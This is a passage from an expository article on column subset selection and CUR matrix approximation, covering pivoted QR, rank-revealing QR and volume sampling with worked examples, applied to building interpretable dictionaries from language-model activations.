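# Column subset selection and CUR approximation as a route to sparse feature dictionaries

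## Rebuilding a matrix from a few of its own columns

Column subset selection picks a few columns of a matrix whose combinations approximate all the other columns as closely as possible. CUR approximation selects both columns and rows, and joins them through a small third matrix. Both methods belong to numerical linear algebra. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, trace the classical selection algorithm to 1965 and the name CUR to the early 2000s. They give two usual reasons for preferring CUR to other ways of compressing a matrix. It can take less computation, and it is easier to interpret because someone who knows the data can recognise the original columns and rows.

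Researchers who study how language models work internally want something similar. They record very large tables of numbers from a model and look for a manageable set of vectors that they can use to rebuild the table and that people can interpret.

### The activation matrix

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through one or more layers. At each layer, it produces a list of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Each position in the list is a coordinate, or a neuron if a single unit of the network computes it. Placing the activations of n tokens from one layer side by side gives the activation matrix A, with d rows and n columns. Each column is the activation of one token in its context, and each row contains the values of one coordinate across all n tokens.

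Such matrices are extremely wide. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worked with 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, even though their model was deliberately small, with a single layer. Much of the statistical literature puts one data point in each row instead, so rows and columns are swapped in its formulas.

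### The best approximation of a given rank

A matrix has rank k if k vectors, and no fewer, suffice to build all its columns. Activation matrices rarely have low rank exactly, but a matrix of low rank may lie close to them, and the singular value decomposition finds the closest one. It writes

A = WΣVᵀ = σ₁w₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the left singular vectors w₁, w₂, … have d entries each, have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … have the same properties and n entries each. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive numbers that measure how much each term contributes. (Textbooks usually write U for the left factor, a letter that CUR needs for something else.)

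Keeping the first k terms and dropping the rest gives A_k, the best rank-k approximation. Write ‖M‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix M, its squared Frobenius norm. Then

‖A − A_k‖² = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

and no matrix of rank k or less has a smaller error. This is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. It holds for every way of measuring the size of a matrix that rotations leave unchanged, including the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value.

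The same fact applies to linear encoding, where one linear map turns each activation into k numbers and a second turns those numbers back into an activation. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis, 2015) explains that no such pair of maps has a lower reconstruction error than the pair built from the top k singular vectors. This is principal component analysis (PCA), except that PCA ordinarily subtracts the average data point first. The error of this pair is therefore a lower bound on the error of any method restricted to k actual columns.

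### Why singular vectors are hard to read

Multiplying the decomposition by vᵢ and dividing by σᵢ gives wᵢ = Avᵢ/σᵢ, so each left singular vector is a weighted sum of the activations of all n tokens. In Bricken and colleagues' data, each one blends 8 billion contexts.

Researchers complained about such blends before language models existed. Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2007), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, imagine a table about people in which one of the significant factors is half of age, minus 0.71 times height, plus half of income. The factor may account for much of the variation, but it is hard to say what it measures. They also cite three biologists, Kuruvilla, Park and Schreiber, who had used singular vectors on gene-expression data, called them "completely artificial" and asked for a basis of actual experiments instead. Hamm and Huang (2019), in *CUR Decompositions,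 Approximations, and Perturbations*, ask what one learns from finding two vectors that capture most of the data if each combines every gene. Epperly and colleagues compare a formula that predicts a person's weight as 0.45 times height in centimetres plus 0.05 times age in years with one that predicts it as 340 times the first singular vector minus 110 times the second.

Negative entries add to the difficulty. Many neurons produce only zero or positive values, but singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another, and two vectors without zeros can be perpendicular only if some of their entries are negative. Columns chosen from the data keep its non-negativity and its zeros, as *A literature survey of matrix methods for data science* (2019) points out.

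A chosen column also comes with the token that produced it, so one can look up the sentence. Leask and colleagues (2025) base their method on this in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, where every dictionary element is a model's activation at one point in the network for a specific prompt and token.

How much this is worth depends on the data. Bodor, Csabai and colleagues (2012), who present *rCUR*, a software package for gene data, describe CUR as interpretable to the extent that the original data are. A gene has a name and often a known function. The activation for the token "bank" in a sentence about a river may reflect the word, the topic of the passage, its grammar and several other things at once, and the sentence alone does not show which mattered. Singular vectors are also not completely opaque, since one can list the tokens whose activations point most strongly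 along them and look for a common theme, much as Bricken and colleagues do with their own learned vectors. The advantage of a chosen column is that it comes from a known piece of text, though it may not have a single definite meaning.

### Projecting onto the chosen columns

Let C be the d-by-k matrix that holds the chosen columns. Rebuilding an activation a from them means finding k coefficients x, the code of a, such that Cx is close to a. The pseudo-inverse C⁺ delivers these coefficients. To define it, take the singular value decomposition of C itself, C = W_CΣ_CV_Cᵀ, keeping only the positive singular values, and set

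C⁺ = V_CΣ_C⁻¹W_Cᵀ.

To see that C⁺a is the right code, split a into two parts. The first, W_CW_Cᵀa, lies in the span of C, that is, among the vectors that combinations of the chosen columns can reach. The second part is the remainder, a − W_CW_Cᵀa, and is perpendicular to every chosen column. By Pythagoras, for any code x,

‖a − Cx‖² = ‖W_CW_Cᵀa − Cx‖² + ‖a − W_CW_Cᵀa‖².

The last term does not depend on x. The term before it becomes zero for x = C⁺a, because

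CC⁺a = W_CΣ_CV_Cᵀ · V_CΣ_C⁻¹W_Cᵀa = W_CW_Cᵀa.

So no code has a smaller squared error than C⁺a. If the chosen columns are linearly dependent, other codes have the same error. Each of them equals C⁺a plus a nonzero vector that C sends to zero. That vector is perpendicular to C⁺a, so adding it makes the code longer. The pseudo-inverse therefore gives the shortest of the least-squares codes.

Doing this for all n activations at once gives the k × n code matrix C⁺A and the reconstruction CC⁺A. The squared error of the reconstruction is the sum of the squared errors of its columns, and each of those is as small as possible, so CC⁺A is the best approximation to A that uses only combinations of the chosen columns. Epperly and colleagues prove the same for every norm that rotations leave unchanged, though in the spectral norm another matrix may do equally well.

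When C is a single column c, C⁺ is cᵀ/‖c‖², so the coefficient of an activation a is its inner product with c divided by the squared length of c.

### Column subset selection, with an example

The problem can now take its exact form. Given A and a number k, choose k columns of A so that

‖A − CC⁺A‖²

is as small as possible. Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas (2008), in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Column Subset Selection Problem*, state it in this way, with exactly k columns, and compare the result with A_k. Since CC⁺A has rank at most k, its error cannot fall below that of A_k, and the usual measure of quality is the ratio between the two errors. Drineas and colleagues relax the count: they allow more than k columns and still compare with A_k, which makes good algorithms easier to find.

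Computing the error of one choice of columns is routine, but there are too many choices to check them all. Eight billion columns form about 3 × 10¹⁹ different pairs, even before counting larger sets.

A very small case shows all the quantities. Take a model with two neurons and three tokens, whose activations are

(2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1),

and let k = 1. The squares of all entries add up to 10. For the best rank-1 approximation one needs the singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, the matrix with rows (8, 2) and (2, 2). They solve λ² − 10λ + 12 = 0, so they are 5 + √13 and 5 − √13. Rank 1 keeps the first and loses the second, so the smallest possible squared error is 5 − √13, about 1.39. The direction that achieves it is roughly (0.957, 0.290), which is not parallel to any of the three activations.

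If we can use only one of the matrix's own columns, the third gives the smallest squared error. It is c = (2, 1), with ‖c‖² = 5. The inner products of the three activations with c are 4, 1 and 5, and dividing them by ‖c‖² gives the code (0.8, 0.2, 1). The reconstructions are (1.6, 0.8), (0.4, 0.2) and (2, 1). The first two tokens each have a squared error of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8 and the third has none, for a total of 1.6.

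| Vector used | Code for the three tokens | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Top left singular vector, about (0.957, 0.290) | 1.914, 0.290, 2.204 | 5 − √13 ≈ 1.39 |
| Third column, (2, 1) | 0.8, 0.2, 1 | 1.6 |
| First column, (2, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Second column, (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 8 |

Using the best column gives about 15 per cent more error than using the best direction of any kind. The approximation always reproduces the chosen column exactly, so numerical analysts also call it an interpolative decomposition.

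However, the chosen column, (2, 1), is the sum of the other two. If (2, 0) and (0, 1) each represent a single feature, then (2, 1) represents both together, so column selection can choose a mixture over a pure feature.

### Choosing rows as well: CUR

CUR approximation adds a matrix R that consists of r chosen rows of A, and writes

A ≈ CUR.

Choosing columns of an activation matrix selects tokens, each with its piece of text, while choosing rows selects neurons, each with its values over all the tokens. It is doubtful that neurons are good units to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The analogy between neurons and the genes that motivated much of the early work on CUR is therefore weaker than it looks.

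Once C and R are fixed, the matrix U that gives the smallest squared error is

U = C⁺AR⁺.

Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, proves this and credits it to a paper by Stewart from 1999. The reasoning extends the argument for columns. C⁺ on the left projects A onto the span of the chosen columns, and R⁺ on the right projects the result onto the span of the chosen rows. The two losses add up:

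‖A − CUR‖² = ‖A − CC⁺A‖² + ‖CC⁺(A − AR⁺R)‖².

The first term is the error from using only the chosen columns, and the second is the additional error from using only the chosen rows, so CUR can never be more accurate than CC⁺A with the same columns.

In the example, if C is the third column and R is the first neuron's row, (2, 0, 2), then C⁺A is (0.8, 0.2, 1) as before, R⁺ is the transpose of R divided by 8, and U is (1.6 + 0 + 2)/8 = 0.45. The columns of CUR are (1.8, 0.9), (0, 0) and (1.8, 0.9). The squared error is 1.9, of which 1.6 comes from the choice of column and 0.3 from the choice of row. With the second neuron's row, (0, 1, 1), the error would be 6.4. The formula for U is optimal only for the given C and R, and Epperly warns that it cannot make up for a bad choice of either.

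Cross approximation, another common method, sets U to the pseudo-inverse of the small block where the chosen rows and columns meet. Drineas and colleagues use a weighted form of this U. If the block is invertible, the unweighted form reproduces the chosen rows and columns exactly, and computing it doesn't require the rest of the matrix. In the example, the block is the single entry 2, so U is 0.5 and the error rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2. Cross approximation is valuable when every entry of a matrix requires a separate experiment or simulation. The benefit is less clear for activations, because running the model on a text yields whole columns at a time.

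CUR takes less computation to encode a token. In CC⁺A, computing a token's coefficients requires its values at all d neurons. CUR replaces C⁺A with UR, so the coefficients are U times the token's values at only the r chosen neurons.

### Dictionaries, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers describe the same kind of reconstruction in terms of dictionaries. A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, are used to rebuild activations. The code of an activation a is the list of coefficients z for which Dz is close to a. A matrix C of chosen columns is thus a dictionary whose atoms are recorded activations. Drineas and colleagues already called chosen columns "dictionary elements" in 2007.

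In dictionary learning, atoms can be any vectors, and an algorithm searches for atoms and codes together. The codes must be sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients are nonzero for each activation. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) measures current methods against the classical form of the model, in which the coefficients are also non-negative, so an atom is either absent or present to some degree. Least squares enforces neither condition on the codes for chosen columns. If we choose the first and third columns of the example, the second is the third minus the first, so its code is (−1, 1).

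A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more than d atoms, where d is the dimension of the activation. The reason for wanting one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active on any one token. If the hypothesis is right, no method with at most d components can list all the features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the motive for moving from PCA to overcomplete dictionaries.

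Column subset selection can choose more than d columns, which gives an overcomplete dictionary. But once the chosen columns span the whole space, CC⁺A equals A and the projection error is zero, whichever further columns one adds. Column subset selection minimises this error, so from that point on its objective has the same value for good and bad dictionaries.

The pseudo-inverse does not help find a sparse code either, so a different calculation is needed. If all three columns of the example serve as the dictionary for the two-dimensional activations, the activation (2, 1) has the code (0, 0, 1), which uses one atom, and the code (1, 1, 0), which uses two. The pseudo-inverse instead returns (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which uses all three atoms, because it minimises the sum of the squared coefficients rather than the number of nonzero coefficients.

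A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that performs this calculation approximately and learns the dictionary at the same time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder computes the code

f(a) = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e),

where W_e is a matrix of weights, b_d and b_e are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. A decoder then multiplies the code by a second matrix, whose columns are the atoms, and adds b_d back. Training adjusts all these numbers to keep the squared reconstruction error small, together with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. For their 512 neurons they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. The atoms are combinations that training has arrived at, and no atom needs to coincide with the activation of any token. *From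 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls them candidate feature directions. Whether a given atom is something that the model itself uses is a separate question.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The literature on interpretable approximation uses "sparse" in two senses. A sparse code represents each activation with few atoms, while sparse loadings define each feature using few of the original coordinates.

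Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis work with sparse loadings. Their encoder is a d-by-k matrix H, which turns an activation a into the k features Hᵀa. They require each column of H to have at most r nonzero entries, so each feature combines at most r neurons. If those neurons mean something, as genes or financial assets do, what the feature measures can be described in a few words. In the example, PCA with one feature uses both neurons and leaves an error of 1.39. A feature that uses only the first neuron has the values 2, 0 and 2 on the three tokens, and the best linear reconstruction from it leaves an error of 1.5, which is less than 8 per cent higher.

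Sparse loadings don't imply sparse activations, or vice versa. A feature that depends on a single neuron has the sparsest possible loadings but may be active on nearly every token, and all 512 neurons may contribute to a feature that is active on only one token in a million.

Projecting onto chosen columns generally makes neither the loadings nor the codes sparse. The matrix C⁺ usually has few or no zeros, so each coefficient depends on all or nearly all neurons, and a typical token has k nonzero coefficients. CUR with few rows makes the loadings sparse, since its coefficients depend only on the chosen neurons, but the codes usually remain dense. Sparse autoencoders instead have sparse codes and dense loadings, because training penalises the coefficients in the code but lets the encoder use every neuron in the layer.

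## Choosing columns one at a time: pivoted QR and its successors, 1965 to 1996

Checking every possible set of columns is infeasible, so numerical analysts usually pick columns one at a time. The classical method is QR factorization with column pivoting, or pivoted QR. Businger and Golub (1965) introduced it in *Linear Least Squares Solutions* to solve least-squares problems, where choosing columns was an intermediate step.

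### Pivoted QR step by step

The method first chooses the longest column of A. It subtracts from every column a the component along the chosen column, leaving a residual a − q(qᵀa) for each token, where q is the chosen column divided by its length. It next chooses the column with the longest residual, removes that residual's direction from all the others, and repeats. After k steps the residuals form the matrix A − CC⁺A, so the sum of their squared entries is the error that column subset selection is meant to minimise. A token whose activation nearly repeats a chosen one has a short residual, so the method does not choose it.

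The method is called pivoted QR because it writes A, with its columns reordered, as the product of a matrix Q and a triangular matrix R. The columns of Q are the unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, and the inner products fill R. "Pivoting" refers to the reordering of the columns.

In the three-column example, pivoted QR first picks (2, 1), the longest activation. Subtracting its direction leaves (0.4, −0.8) for the first token and (−0.4, 0.8) for the second, a total squared error of 1.6, which is the lowest possible for k = 1. The two residuals are equally long, so the method can pick either (2, 0) or (0, 1) next, and either one brings the error to zero. But because it always picks the mixture (2, 1) first, it never selects just (2, 0) and (0, 1), the pair in which each column might stand for a single feature.

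When columns have d coordinates, every residual is zero after at most d steps, so pivoted QR cannot choose the extra columns of an overcomplete dictionary.

Starting with the longest column can also be a mistake. Suppose 100 tokens have the activation (1, 0) and one has (0, 1.1). For k = 1 the method picks (0, 1.1) and leaves a squared error of 100. Picking any of the others would leave 1.21.

### How badly it can fail

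A theorem of Gu and Eisenstat (1996), in *Efficient Algorithms for Computing a Strong Rank-Revealing QR Factorization*, limits the damage. The columns C that pivoted QR chooses satisfy

σⱼ(C) ≥ σⱼ(A) / (2ʲ√(n − j)) for j = 1, …, k,

where σⱼ is the j-th singular value. Large singular values are desirable here because they mean that the chosen columns are long and point in clearly different directions. The theorem also covers the reconstruction: in the spectral norm, the error is at most 2ᵏ√(n − k) times the error of A_k.

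Both parts of this factor are large. For 8 billion tokens, √(n − k) is about 89,000, and 2ᵏ passes a million at k = 20. The square root reflects how many tokens can share a direction that the method has missed. In the 101-token example, √(n − k) is 10, and the spectral error is 10 where the best possible is 1.1.

A matrix of William Kahan's shows that the exponential part is real too. For positive numbers c and s with c² + s² = 1, its first column is (1, 0, 0, …), its second (−c, s, 0, …), its third (−c, −cs, s², 0, …), and so on. All columns have length one, and after each step the remaining residuals are equally long, so every choice is a tie. If the method breaks ties by taking the columns in order, then with 30 columns, c = 0.6 and k = 29, it leaves out the last column, and the error is 0.0015. The best approximation of rank 29 has an error below 4 × 10⁻⁹, and leaving out the first column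 instead of the last would have given an error of 4.3 × 10⁻⁹.

Such matrices seem to be rare in practice. In the workshop collection of open questions *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems*, Amsel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that pivoted QR works very well on most matrices and ask how to explain the gap between theory and practice.

Gilles (2026), in *Convergence rates for pivoted QR and LU*, supplies part of an explanation. The argument uses the volume of a set of columns, which is the product of their singular values. It is also the product of the residual lengths at which pivoted QR picked them: in the three-column example, √5 × √0.8 = 2. The volume of k + 1 columns cannot exceed σ₁σ₂…σₖ₊₁, the product of the top singular values of A. Since the residual lengths never increase from one pick to the next, the last of them is no greater than their geometric mean. So after k steps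 no token has a residual longer than

(σ₁σ₂ … σₖ₊₁)^(1/(k+1)).

This holds for a matrix of any shape. If the singular values fall off like j⁻ᵖ for some p > 0, the longest residual falls off at the same rate, up to a constant factor. The search for the longest residual can be approximate, which matters when there are billions of tokens. If every pick is at least half as long as the longest available, the bound only doubles. However, the result limits the error of the worst token, not the total error, and 8 billion small residuals can still add up to a large total.

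### Pivoting on the singular vectors

Golub, Klema and Stewart (1976), in *Rank Degeneracy and Least Squares Problems*, studied matrices close to a matrix of lower rank. Their selection method first computes the top k right singular vectors of A and makes them the rows of a k-by-n matrix V_kᵀ. Each token's column in V_kᵀ holds k numbers, the token's weight in each of the k singular vectors. The method then runs pivoted QR on V_kᵀ instead of A, and the chosen tokens' columns of A form C.

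This corrects the mistake with the 101 tokens. For k = 1, V_kᵀ contains 0.1 for each of the 100 ordinary tokens and 0 for the odd one, so the method picks an ordinary token and reaches the smallest possible error.

Let M be the k-by-k block of V_kᵀ that belongs to the chosen tokens. One of the bounds in *Rank Revealing QR Factorizations* (Daniel, Saibaba and Ipsen, 2020) is that the spectral error is at most σₖ₊₁(A) divided by the smallest singular value of M. In the three-column example with k = 1, M is 0.751, so the error is at most 1.33 times the best possible, and the actual ratio is 1.07.

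The task is therefore to find a block M whose smallest singular value is not too small. Hong and Pan proved in 1992 that some choice of tokens always makes the reciprocal of that value at most √(k(n − k + 1)). Amsel and colleagues asked whether pivoted QR achieves this bound or a similar one. The known bad cases for pivoted QR did not have orthonormal rows (perpendicular to one another and of length one), whereas V_kᵀ does.

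The reciprocal can exceed Hong and Pan's value by more than any fixed power of k, even if no token's column in V_kᵀ is much longer than the average. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Iteris*, found a counterexample that shows this with a system of AI agents and verified the proof in the proof checker Lean. They start with a chain of columns much like Kahan's, with signs arranged so that the coefficients needed to express the last chosen column through the earlier ones reinforce one another and grow exponentially. They then add many short columns that make the rows orthonormal but are too short for pivoted QR to pick.

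A different pivoting rule solves the problem. Damle (2026), in *Computing Strong Rank-Revealing Factorizations for Matrices with Orthonormal Rows*, goes back to a rule that Stewart had developed from work by Bischof. At each step it picks the column with the smallest value of

(1 + ‖x‖²) / ‖r‖²,

where r is the column's residual and x holds its coefficients on the columns already chosen. A long residual still counts in a column's favour, but large coefficients count against it. Because the rows of V_kᵀ are orthonormal, one can work out the sums of the numerators and of the denominators over all remaining columns, and at least one column has a ratio no worse than the ratio of the sums. By following this through k steps, Damle proves that the spectral error is at most √(1 + k(n − k)) times the best possible. The rule offers no such protection when applied directly to A, where Kahan's matrix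 defeats it as well.

Damle also gives a randomised version that accepts any column good enough for the proof, so it keeps the same guarantee. In tests with many columns, it was up to a hundred times faster. Ordinary pivoted QR also chose good columns in these tests, so the new rule mainly protects against rare failures.

The guarantee is still weak for very wide matrices. For 100 columns out of 8 billion, √(1 + k(n − k)) is about 890,000. Damle points out that an algorithm by Osinsky has a better bound, which uses the number of rows in place of n when there are fewer rows than columns. With 512 neurons as rows, the factor would be about 200.

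### Swapping columns: strong rank-revealing QR

The methods so far are greedy, meaning that each makes the choice that looks best at the moment and never revises it. Gu and Eisenstat's strong rank-revealing QR allows corrections. It starts from k linearly independent columns, such as those pivoted QR picks. It then swaps a chosen column for an unchosen one whenever the swap would multiply the volume by more than a preset factor η, for instance 2, and stops when no such swap remains.

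The stopping rule also keeps the coefficients small. Any unchosen column can be written as Cx + r, where r is perpendicular to the chosen columns. Replacing the i-th chosen column with Cx would multiply the volume by |xᵢ|, and adding r cannot reduce the volume. So the algorithm would not have stopped if any |xᵢ| were greater than η.

The result is an interpolative decomposition in the stricter sense, A ≈ CX, where X = C⁺A contains an identity matrix for the chosen columns and no entry of X exceeds η in absolute value. Without such a limit, a reconstruction may use very large coefficients that almost cancel. In the Kahan example, reconstructing the omitted last column gives the first column a coefficient of about −312,000. Choosing the last column in place of the first multiplies the volume by about 360,000 and reduces the error from 0.0015 to 4.3 × 10⁻⁹.

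For general matrices, Gu and Eisenstat's guarantee is

σⱼ(C) ≥ σⱼ(A) / √(1 + η²k(n − k)),

and the same square root limits the spectral error relative to that of A_k. The factor 2ᵏ is gone.

The number of swaps is manageable if η is greater than 1. *Revisiting Column Subset Selection Through the Lens of Submodularity* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2026) cites an earlier result that the columns from pivoted QR have at least 1/k! of the largest possible volume. Since each swap multiplies the volume by more than η, there can be at most log(k!)/log η swaps. For k = 100 and η = 2, the maximum is 524, however many tokens there are. Finding one swap may still require examining k coefficients for every token.

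However, the swaps do not favour pure features. In the three-column example, all three pairs of columns have volume 2, so exchanging the mixture (2, 1) for a purer column would not increase the volume.

### Pivoted QR as greedy volume maximization

Finding the k columns with the largest volume is NP-hard. Ipsen and Saibaba use the theory of submodular functions to show how close fast methods come to the maximum, measured by the logarithm of the volume. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a set raises the function's value by at least as much as adding the same item to any larger set that contains the first. The log-volume is submodular because adding a column changes it by the logarithm of the length of that column's residual, which never gets longer as more columns are chosen.

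Pivoted QR always picks the column with the longest residual, so it is the greedy algorithm for log-volume. Results from the 1970s limit how far two methods can fall short of the maximum of any submodular function that starts at zero and never decreases. When choosing k items, the greedy algorithm falls short by at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the maximum, which is below 37 per cent. Swapping single items until no swap helps falls short by at most (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is below 50 per cent. The second bound covers Gu and Eisenstat's algorithm if η = 1, because it then accepts every swap that increases the volume.

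Ipsen and Saibaba are comparing two worst-case bounds when they take the smaller percentage as confirmation that simple pivoted QR deserves its good reputation. If the swapping starts from the columns that pivoted QR picked, the volume can only rise, so the result is at least as good and the 37 per cent bound applies to it too.

A 37 per cent shortfall in log-volume can also mean a large shortfall in volume. If the best ten columns have a volume of 10¹⁰, pivoted QR could choose ten with a volume about 3,000 times smaller and still satisfy the bound. The percentage also depends on the units, because multiplying all activations by 10 adds k log 10 to the log-volume of any k columns without changing which columns the method picks.

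The first of two further difficulties for activations is that a large volume does not guarantee a small reconstruction error. With the 101 tokens and k = 1, pivoted QR finds the column of largest volume, but its squared error is 83 times the smallest possible.

The theorem also assumes that all n columns are linearly independent and that every singular value is at least 1. Rescaling the matrix can satisfy the second condition, but the bound then depends on the smallest singular value. However, 8 billion activations with 512 coordinates each cannot be linearly independent, and neither can the columns in the three-column example, which has only two dimensions.

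For such matrices Ipsen and Saibaba offer a smoothed analysis. They pad the matrix with rows of zeros until it is square, add random Gaussian noise of size ε to every entry, and run the algorithm on the noisy matrix, whose columns are almost certainly independent. They then look at the volume of the corresponding columns in the original. Let C* be the k columns of largest volume. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log-volume of the chosen columns falls short of that of C* by at most

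(1/e) log vol(C*/Δ) + 3k/2, where Δ = δε/(4.7√n).

This does cover matrices with more tokens than dimensions, but it is no longer a 37 per cent bound. The proof requires ε to be smaller than a limit that shrinks roughly like 2⁻ᵏ, and a smaller ε makes the bound weaker. Ipsen and Saibaba say that the bound may be pessimistic. With 8 billion tokens, ten columns and δ = 0.1, it permits a shortfall in log volume of more than 120, so the chosen columns could have a volume e¹²⁰ times smaller than the largest. The older factor k! limits the shortfall to log 10!, about 15, and requires neither noise nor independent columns.

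## Random sampling and the arrival of CUR, 1997 to 2009

Most of the guarantees for pivoted QR and its successors weaken as the number of tokens grows. From the late 1990s, theoretical computer scientists chose columns at random instead, with probabilities computed from the matrix, and proved error bounds that do not depend on the number of tokens. CUR developed over the same period, first as a way to compress matrices from physics and later as a way to interpret data.

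### Skeleton approximations

In 1997 Goreinov, Tyrtyshnikov and Zamarashkin studied what they called skeleton approximations. These consist of k columns of a matrix, k of its rows, and a k-by-k matrix computed from the entries of both. They had in mind the large matrices of scattering problems, which contain blocks close to low rank. Drineas and colleagues summarise their main result: if some matrix of rank k approximates A with spectral error ε, then some choice of k columns and k rows gives a spectral error of at most

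(1 + 2√(kd) + 2√(kn)) ε.

For 100 columns and 100 rows chosen from a matrix with 512 neurons and 8 billion tokens, the factor is about 1.8 million. The theorem also guarantees only that a good choice exists and doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

Later work by the same group chose the rows and columns for cross approximation so that they meet in the k-by-k block of A with the largest volume. *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling* (Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues, 2006) cites the resulting bound that no entry of the approximation is off by more than (k + 1)σₖ₊₁. In the three-column example with k = 1, the largest block is a single entry equal to 2. With the third column and the first neuron's row, the largest error in any entry is 1, and the bound is 2.36. But a matrix of 512 neurons and 8 billion tokens has about 4 trillion entries, so small errors in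 each can still add up to a very large total.

*Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage* applies skeleton approximations to spectro-microscopy, where scanning only some spatial rows and some energy levels exposes the sample to less radiation.

### Sampling columns by length

Frieze, Kannan and Vempala introduced length-squared sampling in 1998. It draws columns independently, each with probability

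pᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / ‖A‖²,

where aᵢ is the activation of token i. The method reads the data twice, once to compute the lengths and once to collect the sample. If the sample contains at least k/ε columns, their span contains a matrix Ã of rank at most k whose expected squared error satisfies

E‖A − Ã‖² ≤ ‖A − A_k‖² + ε‖A‖².

The last term makes this an additive-error bound. That term depends on the size of A, not on how well a rank-k matrix approximates it, so it may be much larger than the error of A_k. If the best rank-100 approximation leaves 1 per cent of ‖A‖², guaranteeing no more than twice that error requires ε to be 0.01, and therefore 10,000 columns. With 512 neurons, any 512 linearly independent columns reconstruct every activation exactly.

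*Fast Monte Carlo Algorithms for Matrices III* (Drineas, Kannan and Mahoney, 2006) develops CUR algorithms whose error bounds have the same additive form. These early methods were very fast, but *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (Mahoney, 2011) acknowledges that numerical analysts did not adopt them. *Algorithmic and Statistical Perspectives on Large-Scale Data Analysis* (Mahoney, 2010) also gives a practical objection. Analysts often rescale all columns to the same length first, and length-squared sampling then picks every column with equal probability.

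### Volume sampling

Deshpande and colleagues generalised the method from single columns to sets. Volume sampling draws a set of k columns with probability proportional to the square of the set's volume. When k = 1, the volume is the column's length, so the two methods are the same.

They proved that the expected squared error of the projection is at most k + 1 times the best possible:

E‖A − CC⁺A‖² ≤ (k + 1)‖A − A_k‖².

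The proof starts from a fact about volume that also underlies pivoted QR: adding a column to a set multiplies the set's volume by the length of the column's residual. For a set T of k columns, the squared error of the projection is the sum of the squared residual lengths, so

vol(T)² · ‖A − CC⁺A‖² = Σⱼ vol(T ∪ {j})²,

where j runs over the columns outside T. Now add this up over all possible sets T. Every set of k + 1 columns appears k + 1 times on the right, once for each column that could have been the last to join. The expected squared error is therefore

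(k + 1) × (sum of vol(S)² over all sets S of k + 1 columns) / (sum of vol(T)² over all sets T of k columns).

The sum over sets of k columns equals the sum of all products of k different squared singular values, and likewise for k + 1. In any product of k + 1 of them, the smallest factor has an index of at least k + 1. So the sum for k + 1 is at most the sum for k multiplied by the squared error of A_k, σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + ….

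In the three-column example, the squared lengths are 4, 1 and 5. So for k = 1, volume sampling picks (2, 0) with probability 0.4, (0, 1) with probability 0.1 and (2, 1) with probability 0.5. The corresponding squared errors are 2, 8 and 1.6, so the expected error is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (Kozyrev and Osinsky, 2026) also uses the exact formula, which gives the same number, 2 × 12/10, where 12 is the product of the two squared singular values and 10 is their sum. The bound is twice 1.39, or 2.79.

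For k = 2, all three pairs have the same volume, so volume sampling picks each with probability 1/3. Every pair leaves no error. Volume sampling therefore picks the pair of pure columns, (2, 0) and (0, 1), a third of the time, whereas pivoted QR never does, but it does not favor pure columns.

Sampling also works on the 101 tokens for which pivoted QR failed, where 100 tokens have the activation (1, 0) and one has (0, 1.1). The odd token is slightly longer than each of the others, but for k = 1 it has only a 1.2 per cent probability of being chosen. The expected squared error is 2.39, compared with a bound of 2.42 and a best possible value of 1.21.

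No method that keeps exactly k columns can guarantee a factor below k + 1 for every matrix. Deshpande and colleagues prove this with a matrix whose columns are the corners of a regular simplex placed very close to a k-dimensional subspace. For k = 1 the simplex has two corners, say (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Projecting both onto the horizontal axis leaves a squared error of 0.02. Keeping either column and projecting onto its line leaves 0.0396, almost twice as much, and the ratio approaches 2 as the points move closer to the axis.

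The squared error is at most k + 1 times that of A_k, so the error itself is at most √(k + 1) times as large. For 100 columns, this factor is about 10, regardless of the number of tokens. It is not directly comparable with the spectral bounds for pivoted QR, because the Frobenius error of A_k combines all the discarded singular values and can be much larger than σₖ₊₁.

Because the average is at most k + 1, at least one set of columns does this well. Kozyrev and Osinsky describe a deterministic algorithm that finds such a set. It picks one column at a time, always the one that would give the lowest expected error if volume sampling chose the rest. The expected error never rises between steps, so the final error is no greater than the original average.

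### Sampling from the residual

Deshpande and colleagues also improved length-squared sampling by running it in rounds. Their method, adaptive sampling, draws a first batch by squared length and subtracts from each activation its projection onto the span of that batch. It then draws the next batch with probabilities proportional to the squared lengths of the residuals.

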